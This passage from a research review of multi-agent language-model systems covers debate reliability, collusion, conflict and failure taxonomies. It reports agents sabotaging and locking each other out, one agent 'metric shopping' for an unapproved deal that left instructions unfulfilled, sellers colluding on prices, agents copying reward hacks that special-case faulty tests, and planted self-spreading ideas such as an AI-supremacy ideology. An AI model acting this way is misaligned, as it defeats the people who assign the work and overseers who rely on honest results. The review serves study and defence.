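The risk of collapse varies widely between models. Among six Qwen models, the share of correct majorities lost ranged from 5% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B changed their answers about equally often, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet only 2.2%, so how often agents change their answers is a poor measure of a debate's quality. Most collapses (149 of 253) began in the first round of discussion, but early disagreement also preceded corrections, so stopping a debate whenever agents disagree would prevent corrections as well as collapses.

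### Unanimous and wrong

Many systems stop a debate as soon as all agents agree. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how safe this is with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The agents answered 4,158 questions with up to ten options each, in subjects from mathematics to law, and had three rounds to revise their answers.

The agents disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) they ended up unanimously wrong. This share was 12% in mathematics and 35% in law. On another 117 questions, the agents agreed from the start and also ended up unanimously wrong.

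These counts imply that a unanimous final answer was wrong about 5% of the time when the agents had agreed before the debate, and about 25% of the time when they had first disagreed. Disputed questions are probably harder, so the debate did not necessarily cause the difference. But a system that records only the final agreement loses the initial disagreement, which is a useful sign that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

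Wang and colleagues use the agents' stated probabilities to decide when a person should take over. Their software averages the probabilities for each option and shortlists every option above a threshold. It sets the threshold using questions with known answers, so that the shortlist contains the right answer at least 95% of the time. The system acts if the shortlist has only one option and gives the list to a person if it has several.

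The threshold adapts to the subject. In the last round, an option in mathematics needed an average probability of at least 26% to stay on the list, and lists had one entry on average. In law, the agents were so often confidently wrong that the threshold was only 0.3%, and lists had seven entries on average.

In the final round, the method flagged 82% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 32% of the unanimous right ones. Because right answers were far more common, people would have to review more than two right answers for every error caught. In law, the method flagged nearly everything, leaving lawyers to review almost every answer themselves. In mathematics, it caught only 11% of the unanimous errors. A much simpler rule, which flags any answer with an average probability below 95%, did about as well overall, catching 79% of the errors and flagging 27% of the right answers.

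The 95% guarantee applies to shortlists on average, not to each case. It holds only if new questions resemble those used to set the threshold and the number of rounds is fixed in advance. Stopping at the first round that leaves a single option breaks the guarantee, though in most subjects these early answers were still more accurate than answers the agents simply agreed on.

### When to overrule a majority

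When agents split their vote, the minority is sometimes right. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied three agents from different companies that debated 1,754 questions for two rounds. The vote ended two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them (25.5%). The majority vote scored 74.3% overall. Siding with the minority only when it was right would have raised this to 84.3%.

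Always siding with the minority would usually give the wrong answer, because the majority is usually right. A rule for overruling the majority improves accuracy only if more than half of its reversals are correct, because each wrong reversal cancels out a correct one.

| Rule | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
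| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Small statistical classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

He et al. suggest that GPT-4o failed as a judge because it shares the debaters' blind spots. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) adds that language-model judges tend to favour longer answers and answers in certain positions. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a stronger judge might do better.

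The classifier relies mainly on how the agents behaved, such as whether the minority held its position, offered new arguments or won agreement from the other side. It also uses GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, but still gained 1.4 points without them. It did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were right, because it is easy to detect in the debate when a minority points out a miscalculation. Most of its wrong reversals were on science and technology questions, where a mistaken agent can argue persistently and well.

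The gain of 1.7 points is probably overstated, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. With a single threshold for all benchmarks, the gain was at most 1.1 points. Training the rule also requires questions with known answers, which a team may not have for a new kind of task.

### Scattered facts and an unreliable source

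In all these experiments, the agents were given the same question. Real teams often have to combine information that only some members hold. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with hidden profiles, a type of task from research on human groups. Four agents had to choose between two options in a hiring, investment or property decision. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them.

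Suppose a company uses four agents to choose between two candidates. All four agents know the same three strengths of the first candidate and the same one strength of the second. Each agent also knows one more strength of the second candidate that no other agent knows. Every agent therefore counts three strengths against two and prefers the first candidate, even though together they know five strengths of the second.

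A vote without discussion would fail every time in this task, no matter how many agents took part. To succeed, the agents have to mention their private facts, and the others have to put those facts ahead of the apparent consensus. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running on the other Claude models did so in only 17% to 36%, worse than a coin toss. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed at sharing and using information, not at weighing it.

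In Anthropic's other test, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by noticing contradictions with the honest reports. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

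In both tests, one source may disagree with the others. In the hidden profile test, that source has the decisive fact, and an agent that trusts it more is more likely to change its mind for the better. In the scout test, that source may be lying, and the same extra trust leads to more mistakes. Making agents more trusting in general therefore helps in the first test and hurts in the second, while making them more sceptical does the opposite.

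In both cases, it helps to weight each report by how reliable its source is. If a source is right with probability r about a yes-or-no question, its report should multiply the odds of the answer it gives by r/(1 − r). A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5. One report from the better source should therefore outweigh five independent reports from weaker ones, since 1.5⁵ is about 7.6. A source that is right half the time multiplies the odds by 1, so its reports should have no influence.

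Agents rarely know these probabilities. People estimate them from reputation, and they use courts and peer review to test a lone witness's claims instead of simply accepting or dismissing them. Anthropic points out that agents have no equivalent yet. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can get better at telling the two situations apart. But the scouts' lies were detectable only because other scouts could see the same things. If an agent in a hidden-profile task invented a private fact, no other agent could contradict it, and the group would need outside evidence to discover the lie.

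## Shared mistakes, conflict and the spread of cheating

Correlated errors make voting less reliable, and they cause other problems when agents act on a shared project, queue or market. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time. When one agent breaks a rule and gets away with it, other agents that see the result often break the rule too.

### Thirty agents and one branch name

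Two copies of a language model contain the same network, so both assign the same probability to each possible continuation of a given prompt. The software picks a continuation at random according to these probabilities, but chance matters little when one continuation is much more likely than the rest. Copies differ only in the text they have received so far and in the software around them, whereas people given the same assignment bring different experience to it.

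Anthropic observed the effect in an early version of its game-building experiment. Thirty agents started at the same time and had to name their branches (separate lines of changes to the shared code), and eighteen of them chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm had to build something impressive, more than half of its agents chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

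Agents that all make the same error can bring down a system. Suppose 20 agents each have a 5% chance of making a certain bad decision. If they decide independently, one of them gets it wrong on average, and the chance that all 20 do is practically zero. If they always decide alike, all 20 get it wrong 5% of the time, and none do the rest of the time. The average is one error in both cases, so they look the same in a test that reports only the average error rate.

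Some choices are harmless when one agent makes them but do serious harm when many do. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents started background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. Such constant requests give an agent an advantage only if the others don't do the same. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

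Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for such cases, but whether this works depends on the agents' prompts and how readily the model cooperates. The queue could also limit how often each agent may ask, which would work even with uncooperative agents. Anthropic expects more variety in practice than in its experiments, because agents will have different histories and not all run on Claude.

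### Sellers that stop competing

In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods in a Bertrand game, a standard model of price competition. The agents sold identical products with identical wholesale costs, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Buyers in this model choose the cheapest seller, so each seller can win the whole market by slightly undercutting the others, which should push the price down almost to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

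Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, and they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but equal prices alone are weak evidence, since competing sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price. A common price that stays well above cost would be stronger evidence of a cartel.

In simulations for *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that seller agents could drift into strategies that kept prices high, even without an explicit communication channel. Telling the agents not to collude was often insufficient as long as collusion was profitable and nothing in the environment enforced the rule. For a company that runs several such agents, auditing prices is therefore a better safeguard than a prompt instruction not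 to collude. Similarly, when agents competed for scarce, cheap computing time, two of them could speed up each other's jobs and delay everyone else's.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Similar agents do not automatically get along when their instructions conflict. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same Python server program and told each to translate it into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

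Agents on every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic distinguishes four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All agents but one gave up |
| Truce | All agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter another way |
| No settlement | The conflict was still going on at the end |

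With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the successful episodes, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and no hostile intentions. They removed their harmful code, apologised in written notes and asked for a person to step in.

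The newer models reached better endings, but greater capability did not reliably make them more cooperative along the way. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. A more capable agent carries out its decisions faster, including a decision to lock out a colleague. Anthropic suspects that cooperation also requires agents to consider what the others are trying to do and to be willing to stop and leave an ambiguous decision to a person. This willingness to stop conflicts with developers' desire for agents that can work for hours without help. Such agents have to get past obstacles by themselves, and they can mistake another agent for an obstacle.

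A truce between agents can also fail the people who gave them their instructions. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The deal, which no person had approved, left two of the three instructions unfulfilled. The truce rate measures only how often the agents stopped fighting, so a high rate doesn't show that they reached the right result.

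### A test that no honest answer can pass

Agents can also spread misconduct without any conflict. Reward hacking means passing an automated check without doing the task the check was meant to test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how it spreads between agents, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance.

The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. For example, a test might require a function that adds two numbers to return 5 for 2 + 2. An honest agent submits the correct code even though it fails the test, or reports that the test is faulty. A cheating agent adds a special case that returns 5 for those two numbers. The instructions forbade special cases and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

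Among agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% of agents (133 of 408) cheated even though the record was still empty.

The first cheats came from a plain description of how the system graded work, not from teamwork. The team instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents that worked alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of team agents with an empty record, only 4 of 68 did.

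The table gives the main results, all for the model gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Alone | 7% |
| In a team's first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work in the record | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged the cheat, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| On a new problem, after an accepted cheat on the first | 70% |
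| On a new problem, after an empty record on the first | 32% |
| In a network, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In a network, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

The 94% and the 4% come from live teams, where a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid therefore also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. With this model, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, so most of the effect comes from the accepted cheat rather than the shared problem.

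### Permission or method

An accepted cheat suggests to other agents that the system tolerates cheating, and it also gives them working code. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat but varied the record of it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Apparent approval therefore encourages copying, but most agents copied the cheat even without it.

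Vaid also used a probe on the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to detect whether the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the comparison of labels in the larger model is better evidence.

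Rejecting a cheat is thus only a partial defence. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record (34%) cheated too. That rate is far above the 6% for team agents with an empty record and no sentence about acceptance, but below the 44% for single agents that had read that sentence. The experiment therefore shows that many agents cheat despite seeing a rejection, but it is weaker evidence that the rejected example caused them to cheat. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

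The carry-over to new problems was also mostly limited to agents that could still see the first record. The 70% figure comes from agents that solved both problems in one conversation, so that record was still in their context. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after an empty record.

### One cheater among 256 agents

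For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code.

On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Some of this rise may have come from seeing honest attempts fail rather than from seeing cheats. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, although these networks also had a planted cheater. Whether cheating spreads can therefore depend on the problem, and two problems are too few to estimate how often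 it does. The gap between 44% and 2% may also partly reflect this difference, because agents on the problem where cheating rose were more likely both to cheat and to have neighbours who cheated.

Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30%. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Timing mattered, because after a warning 82% of agents still copied a cheat that the system had already accepted, compared with 20% for a cheat with no label. A warning in the team chat also worked much better than a note above an honest agent's code in the record. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

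### Models that copy and models that report

The models differed widely. The table shows how many agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, one or three.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The study covers six commercial models, but 16,129 of its 20,111 agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. The total also counts each agent once per round, so repeated counts of the 2,292 live agents in the networks make up almost half of it.

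Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the reverse order. They trained two small open models until they learned to trick a leaky test system, then showed their code to other models as examples from a teammate. The examples came from other tasks, so a model could copy the trick but not the answer. When the examples came from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on the number of examples, and GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1%. When they came from the other, whose trick looked less like ordinary testing code, Opus 4.7 cheated in less than 20%.

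GPT-5.5 also cheated after being given examples from the first source, in up to a quarter of the cases where its first attempt failed and it could try again. The two studies tested different versions of the companies' models on different tasks, so neither supports a general ranking of companies. No one appears to have repeated Vaid's experiments yet, though Hu and colleagues tested the same idea under other conditions.

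Their mathematical model helps explain why cheating spreads in some settings and dies out in others. Suppose a small share x of the accepted solutions in circulation are cheats, and each new agent sees k of them. A share of about kx of the agents then sees one cheat. Let θ be the probability that such an agent cheats too, and u the probability that an agent that sees no cheats solves the task honestly. Since only accepted solutions go on to the next agents, the new share of cheats is approximately kθx/u. It grows if

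R = kθ / u

is greater than 1. Suppose agents see five solutions, and one cheat among them leads 10% to cheat. On an easy task that 80% solve honestly, R is 0.63 and cheating fades. On a hard task that 25% solve, R is 2 and the share of cheats doubles at first.

Across all tasks in the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats as code passed from agent to agent, but on hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. In one set of chains, cheating increased, and the code comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

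This also shows the main limit of planting a faulty test. No honest solution can pass the tests in Vaid's problems, so honest solutions are never labelled as accepted and cannot displace the cheats. Most real tests accept correct code, so cheating should spread less easily with them. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so those experiments don't show how often one would arise in a working team.

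Cheating can harm a team even if no other agent copies it. Hu and colleagues had orchestrators assign tasks based on each agent's past results. Several orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same agent, because its record of passed tests looked better. Review let fewer cheats through but also blocked some genuine solutions.

### Ideas that agents pass on

Planted ideas have proved easier to stop. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents a belief and an instruction to spread it, using wording they had refined over many generations to help it spread. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted the cause of whale welfare and began writing software to translate whale sounds. Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but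 not among those running Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

The researchers also tested longer chains of meetings. In each meeting, two agents talked briefly, then lost the conversation and kept only their files. Messages that asked agents to perform an action and pass the request on could spread over many meetings. More capable models were not always less susceptible. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Agents without a task were more susceptible than busy ones, partly because busy agents forgot to pass the message on.

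A short paragraph in the agents' standing instructions warning of self-spreading ideas made them almost completely immune. This protection held even when the researchers refined the messages specifically to overcome it, and some warned agents persuaded the others to delete the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that they had great success. They consider the risk real but currently limited.

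This reassurance does not extend to cheating, because a cheat helps an agent pass the test, whereas a message about whales distracts it from its task. Every agent that Vaid tested had instructions not to cheat, but most still copied an accepted cheat.

### Whether safe members make a safe group

All these results bear on researchers' frequent claim that a team of agents can be unsafe even if every member is safe. Suppose one agent can read confidential customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can send email but cannot open the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen with any forbidden ability that requires two others at once. Checking each agent separately therefore cannot guarantee that the team is safe, though the proof does not show how often teams are unsafe in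 practice.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical guidelines. Ten were consulting assignments inspired by American enforcement cases. In one, the task was to raise the profits of a bank, and the bank in the real case had discriminated against borrowers. On average, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 served the business goal better than a single agent did but followed the guidelines less closely. People who rated 74 of the consulting proposals, without knowing which came from teams, gave the teams an average of 0.38 out of 1 for ethics and the single agents 0.72. Single agents also refused more assignments, but this explains only about a fifth of the ethics gap in the automated ratings.

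The logs suggest two causes. First, dividing the work gave many agents a part too narrow for the ethical problem to come up. An agent that only prepares financial projections, for example, has little reason to consider whom the plan might hurt. Second, when agents did object, their teammates ignored them and then stopped messaging them. In a software task, most agents working alone added explicit safeguards against recommending fake news, while most teams left them out.

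The gap varies with the model and the task. With the newer Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consulting assignments and in a hospital task, but stayed the same for news recommendations. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with the GPT models they tested. Better training of individual models can therefore make a team safer, but it may not do so for a given task.

Groups can also settle on a position that their members would not choose by themselves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, let 50 copies of a model choose repeatedly between two opinions after seeing how many of the others held each one. They tested nine models on about 100 pairs of opinions. An agent's probability of choosing opinion A closely followed

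P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where m runs from −1 (everyone else holds B) to 1 (everyone else holds A), β measures the pull of the majority and h the model's own leaning. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds B, an agent chooses A only 6% of the time, so the group stays with B even though every member leans towards A. With a stronger leaning of h = 0.3, the group would gradually switch to A.

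Gemma 3 27B could become trapped in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, and ChatGPT on about 30%. For one such pair, adding 35 agents that never changed their minds switched a group of 50 to a new opinion, which it kept after they left. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents could not change the group's opinion permanently. The agents saw only a count of opinions and no arguments, so the experiment separates conformity from persuasion. "Misaligned" here means contrary to the model's own leaning, which need not be harmful. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that interaction can create biases that individual models lack, and that the effect varies with group size.

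Agents also coordinated without permission in several incidents outside such experiments in 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines one of them. However, Anderson considers it unclear how strongly the agents influenced one another in these incidents (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*).

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations to test how agents behave together even if each has passed its own safety evaluation. The model by De Marzo and colleagues implies that such a test should also start from bad conditions. In the example with h = 0.1, a group that starts evenly divided moves to A and appears safe. Only a test that starts with most agents holding B would reveal that the group can get stuck on B.

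## Measuring team reliability and tracing failures

A team may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so a single run per task is a weak test of its reliability. Running each task repeatedly shows how often the team fails. To find out why, researchers read the traces of failed runs, or plant errors and check whether the team recovers.

### Eight successes in eight runs

If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k runs, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that all k runs succeed, called pass^k, is pᵏ. The table shows both for eight runs.

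| Success rate per run | At least one success | Eight successes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

The chance of at least one success in several attempts is the right measure when a reliable check can pick out the good attempt, as when software verifies a mathematical proof. But a customer who asks an automated service for a refund gets only one attempt, so a company with many such customers needs the service to succeed every time. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, the service needs a 98.7% chance of success on each run.

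These formulas apply to a single task and can mislead if p is an average over many tasks. In the earlier example, one agent always solves the same six of ten tasks, and another solves each of the ten in 60% of its runs. Over eight runs per task, the first agent scores 60% both for succeeding at least once and for succeeding every time, while the second scores 99.9% and 1.7%. Evaluators therefore have to calculate each measure per task before averaging across tasks.

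If a team succeeded in c of n runs, an unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With four successes in five runs, the estimate for two successes in a row is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate gives 64%, but this shortcut overestimates on average. An unbiased estimate for eight successes in a row requires at least eight runs per task, and team runs are expensive.

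Repeated runs of a single agent also provide a fairer baseline for teams. If a team uses five times as many tokens as a single agent, the agent could make five tries with the same number of tokens. If each try is independent and has a 60% chance of success, and a check can recognise success, the agent would succeed about 99% of the time.

### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Rabanser and colleagues found that the reliability of single agents has risen more slowly than their capability. Across runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and their token use varied widely on open-ended tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Outcomes varied even though the researchers had switched off random word choice wherever a model allowed it. One reason is that the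 load on a server can affect how it rounds numbers, which can change the word a model picks when two are almost equally likely.

Robustness was measured as accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or returned data in a different format. Reworded instructions, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", reduced robustness more, by an amount that varied between models.

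Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination, which can diverge. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user decide which answers to check. For that, the agent must discriminate, reporting higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination has generally improved only on simulated customer service tasks. On open-ended assistant tasks, some of the newest models discriminated less well than older ones.

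Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. Errors in a benchmark can also distort the results. Earlier reviewers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service benchmark, so the researchers used only the other 26. Agents looked more overconfident on the full set, partly because the answer key marked some correct answers as wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks and the judge.

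These measurements do not show how consistent teams are. A team has more points at which two runs can diverge, but also more chances to correct an error, so measuring its consistency requires running the whole team repeatedly.

### Fourteen ways to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams. The teams worked on programming, mathematics and general assistance, and failed 41% to 86.7% of tasks, depending on the framework and benchmark. The researchers sorted the problems into 14 failure modes.

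| Category | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a completed step | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Violating the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against the agent's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
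| | Guessing instead of asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending the task too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are proportions of all recorded failures, not of traces, and one trace can contain several.

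An agent might repeat a step by running a search whose results it already has, or act against its own reasoning by concluding that one file needs a change and then editing another. ChatDev, a framework that simulates a software company, violated a user's requirements when it was asked for a word game that picks a new five-letter word each day without a fixed word bank, and wrote a program with a fixed list. In another case, ChatDev's review passed a chess program that compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess and its bugs made it unusable.

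Agents rarely withheld information, but doing so could be enough to make a task fail. One agent operating a phone app did not tell its supervisor what format the username needed. The supervisor did not ask, and the login failed repeatedly.

To build the taxonomy, six experts studied about 150 traces for more than 20 hours each. Three of them then labelled 15 traces independently, in rounds of five, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

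κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If two people agree on 95% of labels and would agree on 80% by chance, κ is 0.75.

OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. On traces that experts had also labelled, it matched 94% of their labels, with a kappa of 0.77. The 94% is less impressive than it sounds because most failure modes are absent from most traces. The model missed 23% of the failures that the experts had marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were false alarms.

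The categories also reflect a judgement about causes. Cemri and colleagues argue that better design can prevent many of these failures without a better model. But each of the four most common failure modes can also occur in an agent working alone, and the researchers did not label single-agent runs for comparison. Misalignment between agents falls from 32% to about 19% if we exclude cases in which an agent acted against its own reasoning. The study is therefore good evidence of what goes wrong in teams, but weaker evidence that teamwork causes these failures.

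The shares also depend on which teams were in the collection. Three frameworks supplied more than 80% of the traces, and 200 traces came from CodeLlama-7b, a small model that repeated steps in nearly every run. When both ran on GPT-4o, MetaGPT (another simulated software company) had at least 60% fewer failures than ChatDev in each of the first two categories but 1.56 times as many in verification.

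It is less certain which failures ruin a task. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs, and describe an agent not recognising when to stop as one of the more "fatal" failures. The percentages they report for this failure correspond to only 4 of 38 failed runs and 0 of 22 successful ones. If it had no effect on success, a split this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time.

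### Three more programs out of 32

Cemri and colleagues used the taxonomy to repair ChatDev. In some runs, the agent acting as chief product officer had ended discussions before the team had addressed all the user's requirements. They rewrote the role instructions so that only the superior agent could end a conversation, and told the reviewers to look for unusual cases specific to the task. With the same model, success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

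That is an increase from 8 programs to 11, which could easily be due to chance. A second change raised the total to 13 by letting the team keep revising, up to a maximum number of rounds, until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that every review comment had been addressed. On HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, the success rate rose only slightly, from 89.6% to 90.3% with the first change and 91.5% with the second.

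The researchers also tested a mathematics team on 200 problems, with six repetitions, and found that a fix that works with one model may fail with another. Better instructions raised accuracy by about five percentage points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a solver, a programmer and a verifier helped about as much with GPT-4o, but with GPT-4 the gain was under one point and not statistically significant.

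### The taxonomy on newer models

These models are all old now, but researchers have since applied the taxonomy to newer ones. IBM Research and UC Berkeley's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* covers 310 traces of agents investigating faults in computer systems. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 failure modes per trace. Cemri, Pan and Stoica report an average of 5.3 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, where a small mismatch between reasoning and action could set off a series of further failures.

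*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares failed and successful runs on similar work.

| Model | Incorrect checks in failed runs | Incorrect checks in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Part of this gap follows from the definition, because approving a final answer counts as a checking error if the answer is wrong but not if it is right. The rate of repeated steps, the most common failure in the original study, differed much less between failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, steps were repeated in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so some repetition may be a normal part of an investigation.

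Newer work also points to gaps in the taxonomy. *MAADBench* (2026) adds categories for mistakes by a single agent, such as faulty arithmetic, and for errors that an agent inherits from an earlier step. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) proposes generating a separate list of failure types for each system, since a team without distinct roles, for example, cannot have role failures. These lists fit each system better but make systems harder to compare.

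The original taxonomy also assumes that all agents work for the same side. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents served different people or organisations and each had private documents. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The study found 20 failure modes, and no agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Whether an agent contacted the others depended mainly on how the task was worded. In one legal case, the lead agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, but another agent had it and the lead had never asked for it.

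A score for the final result can miss such failures. An agent may leak confidential information while producing a correct document, or win a deal that harms its own client. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore assess each agent's conduct separately, by how well it serves the interests of the party the agent represents.

### Finding the agent and the step

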